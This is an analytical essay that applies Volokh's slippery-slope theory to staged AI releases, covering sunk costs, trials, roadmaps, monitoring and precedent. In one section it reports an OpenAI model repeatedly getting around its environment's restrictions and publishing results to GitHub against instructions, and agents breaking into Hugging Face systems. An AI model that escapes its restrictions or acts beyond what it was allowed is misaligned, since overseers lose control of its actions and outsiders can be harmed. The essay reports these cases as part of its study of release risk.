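Volokh missed such a slope in an article he wrote in favour of cameras that photograph drivers who run red lights. Readers pointed out that drivers could hide behind floppy hats and sunglasses, which would create pressure to fine the car's owner, whoever was driving. An AI company could face a similar problem if it limited a cyber tool to approved security researchers and some of them lent their accounts to friends. Managers who had never liked the limit might still prefer identity checks and closer monitoring to a rule that people openly ignored.

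This can happen even when one person decides, provided that someone else imposed A. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes*, a blog version of part of Volokh's article, gives the example of William Howard Taft, who opposed Prohibition before it took effect because he thought it would be almost impossible to enforce. Once it was law, he was willing as a judge to uphold harsh measures against violators, including warrantless wiretaps. A chief executive might react the same way to a restriction imposed by the board or a regulator.

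Some of the reasons Volokh gives for this reaction would apply in companies. People who respect a restriction stop using the forbidden capability, so the remaining users look more sinister. Managers may also find it easier to call for better enforcement than to admit that a rule was a mistake. But a company losing customers because of its own rule can drop it without a public vote, so a broken rule may also lead back to 0.

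Access restrictions create some demand for monitoring, because a company can't enforce a limit on use if it can't detect violations. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists from using its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News. It also said it had disrupted a group linked to Iran that tried to use Claude to choose targets among American naval forces.

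But a manager who wants monitoring to prevent such attacks may have wanted it before there was any rule to break. An enforcement-need slope requires people who would have opposed the monitoring without the rule but came to support it because users were getting away with breaking the rule. Anthropic's announcements don't show that anyone there changed their mind for that reason.

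## How a first release makes the next one cheaper or less uncertain

If a chief executive's preferences and circumstances stay the same, releasing A won't lead them to release B. But releasing A can change those circumstances by making B cheaper or removing doubts about whether B will work. Volokh suggests asking what a measure would add to the government's information, tools, experience and legal power, and what else the government could then do more cheaply.

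### Information, tools, experience and legal power

Volokh's gun register is an example of information. It is also an example of legal power, because an entry in it might justify a search warrant. His street cameras are an example of tools, and he uses school choice as an example of experience. Some people oppose helping every family pay for private school because they reject the idea, while others like the idea but expect the government to run it badly. Officials learn which schools to admit and how to supervise them by running a small programme. The second group may come to support the large programme if the small one goes well, or become more sceptical if it fails.

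Usage data from one release can help an AI company predict how its next model will behave. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes old conversations, removes the old model's last answer, has the new model write another, and checks how often the new answers contain unwanted behaviour. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations this way. Its forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. The company pays for the infrastructure once and can reuse it for each new model.

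Earlier releases give a company data that helps it predict how its next model will behave. With this method, OpenAI's predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 when it used a public collection of conversations, and by 1.75 when it used its own recent data. To predict how agents based on GPT-5.5 would behave, it also used 120,000 sessions in which its staff had worked with agents based on GPT-5.4. The newer model did worse in most categories of misbehaviour, so information from one release can also count against the next.

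Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that Anthropic launched in January 2026, shows how a company can reuse its tools. It has the same architecture as the company's coding agent, Claude Code, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that people had already noticed Claude Code could do general office tasks, but that its name and programmer's interface discouraged others. The new app took about a week and a half to build, and Claude Code wrote nearly all of the code. That time excludes the team's earlier work on prototypes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork was built in under two weeks using Claude Code* noted.

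Running an agent helps a company learn when to interrupt it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI made the first version of its monitoring for long-running models deliberately cautious. The company has since adjusted the monitoring to cause fewer unnecessary interruptions. A company that had never run such a model would have to guess how cautious to make its monitoring.

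Customers' permission is the closest equivalent to legal power. For its forecasts, OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations only from users who let it use their data to improve its models, so their consent helped the company assess its next product. Contracts could have a similar effect. A hospital that has agreed data protection terms for a chatbot might only need to amend them for an agent. But unlike a gun owner facing a search warrant, a customer can usually withdraw consent or cancel a contract.

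### When a lower cost makes no difference

Even if A makes B cheaper, B doesn't necessarily become more likely when a single company knows in advance what both are worth.

Suppose A is an agent that asks for approval before each action, and B is a version that works unattended and would replace A. Both need the same underlying system, which costs F to build. B costs a further c. Before subtracting these costs, the company earns V_A from A or V_B from B.

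If the company can't offer A, it launches B when B's profit, V_B − F − c, is greater than zero. If it can offer A, B's profit must also exceed A's, which is V_A − F. Being able to offer A adds a condition without relaxing the first one, so it can never make the company more likely to launch B.

For example, let F be $100 million, c be $20 million and V_A be $110 million, so that A makes a profit of $10 million.

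| V_B ($ million) | Profit from B ($ million) | Choice if A is unavailable | Choice if A is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | −5 | No launch | A |
| 125 | 5 | B | A |
| 140 | 20 | B | B |

Once the company has built A, moving to B costs $20 million instead of $120 million. But the company would give up A's $110 million of income, so B must bring in more than $130 million to be worth the change. If B brought in that much, it would have been worth launching at the start. In the middle row, the company doesn't launch B because A is available, so someone who fears unattended agents should want the company to be able to sell a supervised one.

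### What restores the slope

This result depends on B replacing A. But a company can sometimes sell both, as Anthropic did when it kept Claude Code after launching Cowork, and income from the first product can then pay for what the two share. Suppose B would bring in $60 million alongside A. Building B on its own would cost the full $120 million, so the company would lose $60 million. If the company is building A anyway, B costs only $20 million more and adds $40 million to its profit. Even a fully informed company would then launch B because A was available.

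Cowork may be an example. Its short build time suggests that the extra cost was small, but Anthropic might have thought office work valuable enough to justify building the whole system even if it had never made a coding agent. If so, Claude Code made Cowork earlier or cheaper, but Anthropic would have built Cowork anyway.

Time can have a similar effect. If A earns back its $100 million over several years and its sales then fade, the original spending is by then a sunk cost, and B has to cover little more than its own $20 million.

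A shortage of money can also restore the slippery slope. In the last row of the table, B would make a profit of $20 million, so the company wants B from the start. But if investors will lend it only $100 million, it can afford A but not B. A's early sales then pay for the change to B.

Separate budgets can lead a company to choose B even when B is a mistake. In the first row, suppose the research department has paid for A and a different team would sell B. That team would spend an extra $20 million and bring in $115 million, so it would count a profit of $95 million. But B would replace A's $110 million of income, so the company as a whole would be $15 million worse off. Senior managers can prevent this by comparing B with A, but the team has little reason to suggest the comparison. Without A, B would have cost the team $120 million, and the team would probably not have proposed it.

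Volokh mentions that one way to protect the middle position is to buy cameras that would be very expensive to convert, which raises c in the model. A software company could do the same by building systems that are hard to extend, but this would also make harmless improvements more expensive.

### When a trial decides whether B happens

Now suppose the company doesn't know what B is worth. B will bring a profit of $60 million if the agent is reliable enough to work unattended and a loss of $80 million if it isn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Launching B directly has an expected value of ½ × 60 − ½ × 80, or −$10 million, so the company doesn't do it.

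A trial with a few partners costs $5 million and shows which outcome to expect. The company launches B and makes $60 million if the result is good, and stops if it is bad. The trial is therefore worth ½ × 60 − 5, or $25 million. It raises the chance that the company launches B from zero to one half.

This works like the school choice example, but without swing voters. One person can make both decisions and want the same thing throughout. The learning version of the cost-lowering slope therefore applies to companies, even one run by a single chief executive.

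A trial can also make B less likely. If the possible profit were $80 million and the possible loss $60 million, a direct launch would have an expected value of $10 million, so the company would go ahead even without a trial. A trial would raise the expected value to $35 million and cut the chance of B from certainty to one half. An opponent of B therefore needs to know what the company would do without a trial.

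Real trials are less reliable than this. In the original example, suppose the trial gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever answer is right. It is still worth $11 million to the company, but one in five of the launches that follow will lose $80 million. The trial is worth its cost if it is right more than about 64% of the time. This assumes managers allow for its errors, which they may not.

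In economics, a real option is the ability to make an investment later if it then looks worthwhile. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, applies the idea to companies that adopt AI rather than develop it. A company can deploy a system fully, run a pilot or wait. By running a pilot, it learns skills such as preparing data and checking outputs. A pilot is better than waiting if the expected value of this learning exceeds the pilot's cost.

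In the model, the value of deployment depends on the company's own capability multiplied by the capability of the available AI. Suppose deployment costs 100 and the company's own capability is 1. The company will deploy once the AI's capability reaches 100. If a pilot raises the company's own capability to 1.25, it will deploy once the AI's capability reaches 80. If the AI's capability is between 80 and 100, the company deploys only because it ran the pilot.

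Tewari also finds that greater uncertainty about future AI makes both pilots and waiting more attractive but doesn't change the value of immediate deployment. Rapid and unpredictable progress could therefore lead to more pilots, some of which would lead to deployments that would not otherwise have happened. The model leaves out competition and borrowing limits, either of which could push a company to move sooner or later than the model predicts.

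### The argument for learning from deployment

OpenAI calls its version of this approach iterative deployment. According to *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company used to expect a sudden jump to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across all intellectual work. At the time, it saw little to learn from releasing weaker systems, and it initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, so using each one can help make the next one safe. OpenAI adds that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive.

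OpenAI's best evidence comes from a model it designed to work by itself for long periods. When a limited number of staff used the model, it kept trying to get around the restrictions on its environment, where earlier models had stopped. OpenAI's tests had missed this behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions, and then restored limited access. When it replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

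This supports the argument that a small release is safer than a large one. The first release also helped make continued use possible, because OpenAI learned from it which safeguards the model needed. The company does not compare the release with longer laboratory testing, so it is unclear how much it could have learned without giving staff access to the model.

Anthropic used evidence from users' past approvals to justify giving its coding agent, Claude Code, more autonomy. Claude Code used to ask users to approve many of its actions, and they approved 97% of these requests. In auto mode, an automated check reviews the actions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the mode as a research preview and recommended using it in isolated environments. In August 2026, the company made it the default for several types of customer.

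Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one request to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Testers blocked about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects.

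These results are a good reason to distrust approval prompts that users see dozens of times a day. They don't by themselves show that removing the prompts was the best response. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so asking about fewer but larger decisions might also have worked. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps. It said it had used its findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but the data it had published were specifically about Claude Code.

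Critics of iterative deployment ask how much evidence a company should need before it releases anything. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argued that the company's account favoured release unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune (2025). In some other safety-critical industries, the burden of proof is on developers, who often have to show before deployment that they can't reasonably reduce the risks any further, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The same paper cautions that a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, can't rule out unknown risks. A company therefore has reason to begin with a small release, and to doubt the argument for a large one afterwards.

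Information from A is also least useful when B is very different. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. It warns that past conversations may not match how people use a more capable model after a major product change. A company could learn a lot about its next supervised agent from the current one, but much less about an agent that works unattended for days.

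Companies also don't always stage a release mainly to learn. In June 2026, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a small group of partners at the request of the American government, which also approved the partners. OpenAI also cited uncertainty about the model's risks, according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. But it had already planned the wider release, as with Astra's advanced cyber functions, and expected it within weeks. Lessons from the first release could delay or cancel the second, but could hardly make it much more likely.

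### Harm to people outside the company

In all these calculations, value means value to the company. Harm to other people counts only if it reduces that value, for example through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. A company can therefore gain from a trial that leaves everyone else worse off.

Suppose that B, when it succeeds, also does $100 million of harm to people who can never claim compensation. The trial is still worth $25 million to the company. But the company now launches B half the time, so the trial causes $50 million of expected harm to others, for an overall loss of $25 million. Without the trial, the company would not have launched B, and there would have been no harm. Volokh similarly argues that people who oppose a government policy in principle may not want officials to learn how to carry it out efficiently.

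A company is also more likely to learn about harms that it measures. To compare auto mode with manual approval, Anthropic used a model to grade real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Anthropic's examples of serious harm, deleting data from a working database and leaking a company's entire source code, mostly affect the user or the user's employer. Auto mode is also designed to block actions directed outside the user's own systems, but the published results don't include a separate rate of harm to outsiders.

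Even a limited trial can affect outsiders. OpenAI's long-running model was told to post the results of an experiment only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The model got past its restrictions and also submitted the results to a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later record-setting entries credited it. No harm seems to have followed, though the company couldn't take the information back. In another case, OpenAI's agents did harm people at Hugging Face by breaking into their systems.

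Tewari notes that a staged decision counts as a real option only if its possible losses are limited and the company has a meaningful choice later. A trial may limit the company's losses without limiting other people's.

Some harms may appear only once millions of people are using a system. A trial at 20 companies can't show what would happen to wages if every employer used the same agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists staged release as a way to reduce risk, but also says that layers of safeguards mainly address accidents, malfunctions and misuse, and may do less about systemic risks, which affect society as a whole.

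Companies deciding whether to release a model can also leave out benefits to others. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses a game to model the release of an AI system that both attackers and defenders could use to find software flaws. If defenders get it first, they can start repairing their systems while attackers still have the previous model. Using estimates for models including Claude Mythos Preview, the paper finds that an early release to defenders is better than an immediate public release across the range of costs it examines. The best head start is 12 rounds in one version of the game and 24 in another.

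OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in a similar order in November 2026. A small group of vetted customers got the model first, and OpenAI planned to extend it to all approved customers of the same security programme over the following weeks. Its researchers had already used the model to find 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had begun releasing fixes, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*. If Mozilla fixes a flaw before the wider release, a careless or dishonest customer can't exploit it on an updated browser. A limited release can therefore make a wider release less harmful, even if it also makes the wider release more likely.

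## Sunk investment and product roadmaps

People often argue that a company has put too much into a product to stop now. They may mean that finishing it would require little more spending, that the company still owes money under contracts it has signed, or that stopping would waste what it has already paid. The last argument appeals to sunk costs, which are money or effort that no later decision can recover, and these should not influence a rational decision-maker.

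### Money to spend, money owed and money gone

Suppose a company has spent $80 million training an agent. It must pay $30 million for servers whether or not it uses them, and it needs another $20 million to finish and launch the agent.

| Expected revenue ($ million) | Total if it launches | Total if it stops | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −105 | −110 | Launch |
| 15 | −115 | −110 | Stop |

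The company bears the $80 million and the $30 million whatever it decides, so the choice depends only on the revenue and the remaining $20 million. If it expects $25 million in revenue, it should launch because the next step has become cheaper, although nobody would have started a $130 million project for that return. A manager who expects only $15 million but launches to avoid wasting the $80 million is making a mistake. Outsiders may struggle to tell these cases apart, because in both the company launches a product that loses money overall.

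Ignoring sunk costs can also lead a company to sell more widely. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, give the example of Thomas Edison, whose lamp factory was running below capacity in the 1880s. Making 25% more lamps would add only 2% to his costs, so each extra lamp would cost about 8% of the average cost per lamp. He made the extra lamps and sold them in Europe for much more than they added to his costs. An AI company with idle servers could reason the same way and offer an agent to more customers, or let it run for longer, at prices that would not have justified buying the servers. If the servers are already busy, a wider release of one product takes capacity from another.

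### When a contract for A leads to B

AI companies often agree to pay for computing power long before they use it. In the example above, the $30 million made no difference because the company could pay it either way. Such a contract can change the decision if the company might be unable to pay.

In the risky launch from the earlier discussion of trials, B is equally likely to make $60 million or lose $80 million. A company with $100 million and no debts won't launch B, because launching would leave it with only $90 million on average. But suppose the company had signed a contract for computing power to offer A, has earned almost nothing from A, and now owes the supplier $120 million.

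| $ million | No launch | B succeeds | B fails | Average if it launches B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's money before it pays the supplier | 100 | 160 | 20 | 90 |
| Supplier receives | 100 | 120 | 20 | 70 |
| Owners keep | 0 | 40 | 0 | 20 |

If the company doesn't launch B, it goes bankrupt and its owners get nothing. Launching B gives them an even chance of keeping $40 million, and the supplier bears most of the loss if B fails. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. It is a slippery slope even if everyone reasons well, because the company would not have launched B if it hadn't signed the contract for A.

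The slope disappears if the company has plenty of cash, can raise more, or can cancel the contract. A supplier that sees the danger can also ask for payment in advance. Because the same servers can run many products, having to pay for them gives a company a reason to sell something, but that may not be the B that someone fears.

### Do people really throw good money after bad?

Escalation of commitment means investing more in a failing course of action because of what one has already invested. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to act as a manager making investments. He varied whether they were responsible for an earlier investment and whether it had gone well. Students who felt responsible for a failure put more money into the same option than students whose choice had succeeded.

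Staw's result has not held up consistently. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, tried to repeat it with 365 participants and found no escalation. Participants invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support for Staw.

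Arkes and Blumer found a much larger effect with a different scenario. They told students to imagine running an airline that had put $10 million into developing a plane that radar couldn't detect. When the project was 90% complete, a rival began selling a faster and more economical plane. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the remaining research money to finish the project. Other students were asked whether they would spend $1 million to start such a project when the rival's plane was already on sale, and only 10 of 60 said yes. The answers were the same when the new project cost $10 million.

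But the first group's plane was also nearly finished. Garland and Conlon (1998) studied how completion and past spending affected the decisions of experienced bank managers, MBA students and Chinese graduate students. People were much more willing to invest in projects that were closer to completion, but the typical sunk cost effect did not appear. Garland and Conlon suggest that finishing the project gradually replaces the original reasons for starting it as the goal. If so, a cheap AI agent that is almost ready may be harder to stop than an expensive one at an early stage.

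Another of Arkes and Blumer's results may also have an explanation other than sunk cost. Students imagined that they had paid $100 for one ski trip and $50 for another on the same weekend, and that they expected to enjoy the cheaper trip more. Thirty-three of 61 chose the expensive one. But when other students imagined choosing between the two trips as a free prize, 44 of 86 still chose the expensive one. Some students may have taken the higher price as a sign of a better trip.

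Their theatre experiment is more convincing because it involved real purchases. They randomly assigned season-ticket buyers to pay $15, $13 or $8, and the analysis included 54 people. During the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. The groups did not differ significantly during the last five plays.

Sunk costs can also make people reluctant to replace what they have bought. In another of Arkes and Blumer's experiments, students imagined that they owned a printing company and had just spent $200,000 on either delivery trucks or a new press. A bankrupt competitor then offered them a better press for $10,000. Of those who had bought trucks, 77% accepted, compared with 53% of those who had bought a press. Similarly, managers who have just paid for a system that lets customers approve an agent's actions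 (A) may not want to replace it with one that makes approval unnecessary (B), in which case the money spent on A makes B less likely.

Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined about 100 results. They found that a larger earlier investment increased people's willingness to continue a project by an average of 0.44 standard deviations. If willingness to continue follows a bell curve, about 67% of people with a large earlier investment would be keener to continue than the average person with a small one or none. But the results varied widely. In a computer treasure hunt, for example, most players ignored what they had spent to reach an island when deciding whether to keep digging.

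### What weakens the effect

Training in economics doesn't seem to reduce the sunk cost effect much. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski trip question to 61 economics students who had recently learned about sunk costs, and they did no better than psychology students who had never studied economics. Roth and colleagues also found no significant benefit from familiarity with economic decisions.

The sunk-cost effect weakens with time only for some decisions. According to Roth and colleagues, people feel less need to use something the longer ago they paid for it, which fits the theatre results. But when people had to decide whether to put more money into a project, a long delay made the effect stronger. A company therefore can't assume that managers will become more objective if they wait a few months before deciding on B.

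In an experiment with 100 business students, McCain (1986) found that people at first put more money into a failing investment but later cut back, and that they put in less when other investments were available. An AI company usually has other work for its engineers and servers, which should make it easier to abandon a project.

Sunk costs also tend to have less influence when someone else makes the decision. When Arkes and Blumer described the radar project as another company's, the share of students who wanted to finish it fell from 85% to 64%. Schultze et al. (2012) found that people who had started a course of action judged new information about it too favourably, which partly explained why they put more into it. In staged releases, the managers who start a trial often help interpret its results, and they may read ambiguous results as support for a wider release when a newcomer would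 see a reason to stop.

A company could have one manager launch A and another decide on B, but organisations have their own reasons for continuing. Guler (2007), in *Throwing good money after bad*, studied venture capital firms, which fund young companies in rounds and can stop after any of them. Between 1989 and 2004, firms were less likely to end an investment the more rounds they had taken part in, although the evidence suggested that the expected returns from continuing were falling. These firms were experienced investors in a competitive industry and had strong incentives to maximise profits.

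Guler suggests that internal politics and pressure from other investors may have kept the firms from stopping. Safeguards against one person's bias may even create such pressures, for example if partners who review each other's investments avoid making enemies. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) reviews many possible causes of escalation, of which sunk cost is only one. The essayist Gwern goes further in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, arguing that the convincing examples of sunk cost bias are mostly found in organisations and probably have other causes, such as competition. If so, reminding executives to forget the money they have spent won't do much good.

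Escalation of commitment could lead a single chief executive from A to B without voters or a shifting majority, and it isn't one of Volokh's seven mechanisms. But the mixed results make it a weak basis for predicting that a chief executive will go on to B. A stronger prediction would need signs that the chief executive feels responsible for A, that B is nearly finished and that the company has few other uses for the money.

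### How a roadmap raises the cost of stopping

A product roadmap sets out what a company intends to build and when. It may begin as an internal plan, but once the company acts on it, other people have reason to expect the next step. Customers plan around a public date and may want refunds if a promised feature never arrives. Investors may include revenue from that feature in their forecasts.

The company may also have hired a team for B. Volokh observes that political movements rarely disband after a victory, partly because they have paid staff who want to keep their jobs and know how to run the next campaign. A product team that has just finished A is in a similar position, and B is an obvious next proposal.

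Suppose tests now suggest that B will lose $10 million. The company would cancel B if doing so were free, but if refunds, redundancy pay and broken contracts would cost $15 million, launching is $5 million cheaper. The company hasn't yet paid that $15 million and can avoid it by launching, so choosing to launch isn't the sunk cost mistake.

If the company can pay $3 million to delay B and fix it so that it at least breaks even, that costs less than cancelling B or launching it now. A roadmap may therefore make B more likely to happen eventually without making it happen on time.

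People who want B can create such commitments deliberately. Arkes and Blumer cite a nuclear industry executive who wanted to get new plants under construction before the anti-nuclear movement found out, because nobody sensible would abandon a $2.5 billion project. Arkes and Blumer are only partly right to call this reasoning irrational. Finishing a half-built plant costs less than building a new one, so it may be sensible even if starting the plant was a mistake. A product team could put a chief executive in a similar position by promising B to customers before the safety review is complete.

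Even so, a roadmap that included both A and B from the start, like OpenAI's plan for Astra's advanced cyber functions, is poor evidence that A caused B. Slippage requires that A put B on the roadmap or made B harder to remove, for example because customers who liked A signed contracts for B.

### Political momentum and its corporate counterpart

Political momentum also works by changing what people expect. In one of Volokh's examples, just before the Brady Bill passes, 210 members of the House support handgun registration and 225 oppose it, some only because they fear the gun lobby. After the lobby loses the Brady vote, registration would pass if eight opponents changed sides. They might do so because they fear the lobby less, even if their view of registration hasn't changed and the lobby hasn't lost any supporters.

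A win also affects activists and donors, who tend to prefer close contests to lost causes and certain victories. The win can help either side. When New York repealed its state prohibition law in 1923, only four years after the Eighteenth Amendment introduced national Prohibition, opponents of Prohibition realised that a movement they had thought unbeatable could lose.

A chief executive who makes every decision alone doesn't need to guess who will win, but everyone else in the company does. If the head of product gets a trial approved over finance's objections, other managers may assume that a general release will follow and stop arguing against it. Ambitious engineers may ask to join the team. The chief executive then hears fewer objections and has a stronger team available, which makes B more likely even if the chief executive's views haven't changed.

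Outside firms make similar guesses. Suppose a software firm can spend $2 million adapting its product to work with B. It will earn $5 million if B launches and nothing if it doesn't, so the work is worthwhile if the chance of a launch is above 40%. If the success of A raises the firm's estimate from 30% to 50%, it goes ahead. Its work makes B more useful to customers, which gives the company more reason to launch B. The software firm has more reason to invest as a launch becomes more certain, unlike donors, who may lose interest once victory looks certain.

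In a company, a product roadmap can play the part that political momentum plays in legal slippery slopes. A successful first release, or a public date for the next one, leads people to expect the next release and prepare for it, which helps make it happen. This matters most when the next release (B) depends on other people's work. It matters much less when a company removes an approval prompt from its own product, because nobody outside the company has to prepare for that.

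Volokh suggests that legislators can limit momentum by relaxing an old gun control when they add a new one, so that neither side looks stronger afterwards. A company could similarly approve a trial and set stricter conditions for a general release in the same decision. Other managers would have less reason to think that the head of product always wins.

### Whether spending forces a release

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and put its largest planned training run on hold despite the money it had already spent. So even very large investments don't make the next step inevitable.

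However, these cases don't show that spending has no effect. The training run was only delayed, and OpenAI can use the same servers and much of what it learned from GPT-6.1 Astra for another model. Holding back one model therefore costs much less than abandoning the whole investment, and provides little evidence about whether OpenAI would be willing to do that.

A better test would resemble Guler's study of venture capital. It would compare many decisions about similar products, some with large earlier investments and some without, and check whether companies kept going when their own forecasts worsened. AI companies seldom publish those forecasts, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a company that released a product after spending heavily on it would have stopped if it had spent less.

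Public promises don't always bind companies either. According to thezvi, OpenAI fell short of its chief executive's pledge on access for outside evaluators. A customer who has paid for a promised feature may be able to demand a refund, while someone who relied on a promise of better outside evaluation can usually only complain. A company that has promised both a launch date and a safety measure may therefore have less to lose by breaking the safety promise.

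## Past launches as the standard for the next one

An AI company that has released one system without serious trouble can argue that the next isn't much riskier. This argument doesn't depend on what the company has spent or promised. The earlier launch matters because it changes what people regard as normal. Laws can do the same. People infer from a law that it is right, judges extend precedents, and voters let small changes pass.

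### Taking an existing decision as evidence

In 1979, the US Supreme Court ruled that the police did not need a warrant to record the phone numbers a person dialled. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress considered similar tracking of email addresses and web pages. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, the two sides mostly argued about how closely web tracking resembled recording phone numbers, and few people asked whether the court had been right in 1979.

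Volokh calls this habit of treating a law as evidence the is-ought heuristic. He expects it to be stronger among pragmatists than among people whose ideology already answers the question, and weaker when the public sees a law as a favour to special interests.

By that standard, a product launch is weak evidence of safety, because everyone knows the company hoped to make money from it. The chief executive who approved the launch learns nothing from the fact that it happened, but colleagues who arrive later are more likely to infer that the product is safe. An engineer who inherits an agent that can delete files without asking may assume that somebody examined this permission and found it safe. Perhaps nobody did, because the change was too small for a formal review.

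Asking a colleague is easier than asking Congress, but the engineer must first suspect that there is something to ask about. Inherited permissions and default settings are therefore a corporate counterpart to law as a signal. They mainly influence people who took no part in the original decision.

### Precedents that lose their limits

The court in Volokh's epithet example could also slide down the slope without a shifting majority. A later judge may be convinced that epithets deserve punishment but find it arbitrary to punish only bigoted ones, and so allow a wider ban.

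Several decisions can have this effect together. Copyright leaves everyone free to use facts and ideas. The right of publicity, which lets people control the use of their name in advertising, leaves journalists and biographers free to write about them. Volokh thinks some courts and commentators have overlooked these limits, noticed only that both rules are forms of intellectual property, and concluded that legislatures may create any intellectual property right they like.

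A company can forget limits in the same way. Suppose it sells a coding agent that works only on copies of files, and an email agent that writes drafts but can't send them. A manager then proposes an agent that changes live customer records and emails customers about the changes. The manager argues that people already trust the company's agents with their code and email. That trust depends partly on two restrictions that the new agent lacks.

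No rule makes a company follow its own precedents. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and then held back GPT-6.1 Astra, it didn't have to reconcile the two decisions as a court would. Past decisions influence a company mostly because they save work. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI expects that most deployments may need few safeguards beyond those it built for earlier ones.

The framework also contains something close to a legal presumption. When OpenAI fine-tunes a model that it has found to be below the High danger threshold, or distils it by training another model to imitate it, the new version ordinarily needs no additional safety measures. The exception is when OpenAI has reason to believe that capabilities have risen significantly. The same finding could also cover versions of that version, so somebody has to notice when several small gains have added up to a large one.

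When a company reuses a past approval, the approval works much like a legal precedent. A chief executive can set it aside more easily than a judge can overrule a case. But a product team may copy the old safety report without explaining why it fits the new launch, as a judge would normally have to do when applying an old case.

### Small changes and paid reviewers

Volokh's example of small-change tolerance is a ban on .50-calibre rifles. Few people own these rifles, and nobody claims that banning them would have much effect on crime, so most voters would not care. Journalists prefer new subjects, so the sixth step in a series gets less coverage than the first.

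A company pays its safety reviewers to examine proposed changes. They have technical knowledge, access to test results and a real chance of affecting the outcome, so the voter's reason for remaining ignorant doesn't apply to them. But their time is limited too. In a 40-hour week, a reviewer can spend eight hours on each of five proposals, but only half an hour on each of 80. The company therefore needs a rule for deciding which changes to skip, usually based on their size. For example, OpenAI's framework covers incremental updates only if they bring an unexpectedly significant increase in capability.

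Reviewers also have to get along with the people whose work they review. Volokh suggests that appeal judges let minor points in a colleague's draft pass because they can't debate everything and don't want to alienate someone they work with every week. Voters may likewise avoid fighting over small matters for fear of looking extreme. Objecting to the removal of one approval prompt may make a safety reviewer seem petty, so the reviewer may prefer to save the argument for a major launch.

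But splitting a change into small steps doesn't always help its supporters. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes (Reposted)* considers a tax rise from 20% to 40%. If some voters fight even small increases, supporters may find it easier to win one big battle than ten battles over two points each.

Splitting a large change into small steps can make approval more or less likely, depending on how often reviewers refuse a step. Suppose a company would have a 60% chance of approving a large increase in an agent's autonomy if it considered the whole change at once. The product team instead proposes ten small steps, and one refusal ends the series. If reviewers have a 10% chance of refusing each step, independently of the others, all ten pass only 35% of the time. If the chance is 2%, all ten pass 82% of the time. The two routes are equally likely to succeed when the chance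 of refusal is about 5% per step.

Small-change tolerance therefore applies to a company only if reviewers' leniency toward small changes outweighs their extra chances to say no. This is most likely when small changes skip review altogether, because then reviewers get no extra chances.

### Ten per cent at a time

A company's release test can also allow small changes. Suppose the company approves any model that is no more than 10% riskier than the one before. If every new model is the full 10% riskier, the risk after n further releases is 1.1ⁿ times the original.

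| Further releases | Risk compared with the first model |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 times |
| 6 | 1.8 times |
| 12 | 3.1 times |
| 24 | 9.8 times |

With monthly releases, the risk would triple in about a year. This is a version of Rizzo and Whitman's sorites with precedent, except that the company's own test replaces precedent.

A fixed limit on risk stops the slide. If the company refuses to release any model with more than 1.5 times the original risk, it can approve four such releases but not the fifth, which would reach 1.6 times.

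Comparing a model with its predecessor still has advantages. Testers can give both models the same tasks, which is easier than estimating the absolute chance of a disaster. And if the new model will replace the old one, the launch adds only the difference in risk between them. Refusing the twelfth release would prevent a rise from about 2.9 to 3.1 times the original risk. That fairly describes what is at stake that month, but the company never meets to consider the total rise from 1 to 3.1.

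A stricter rule can fail in the same way. Suppose the company allows no increase in risk, but its tests can't detect a difference of less than 15%. If each release is 10% riskier than the one before, each will appear as safe as the last, and after twelve releases the risk will have tripled.

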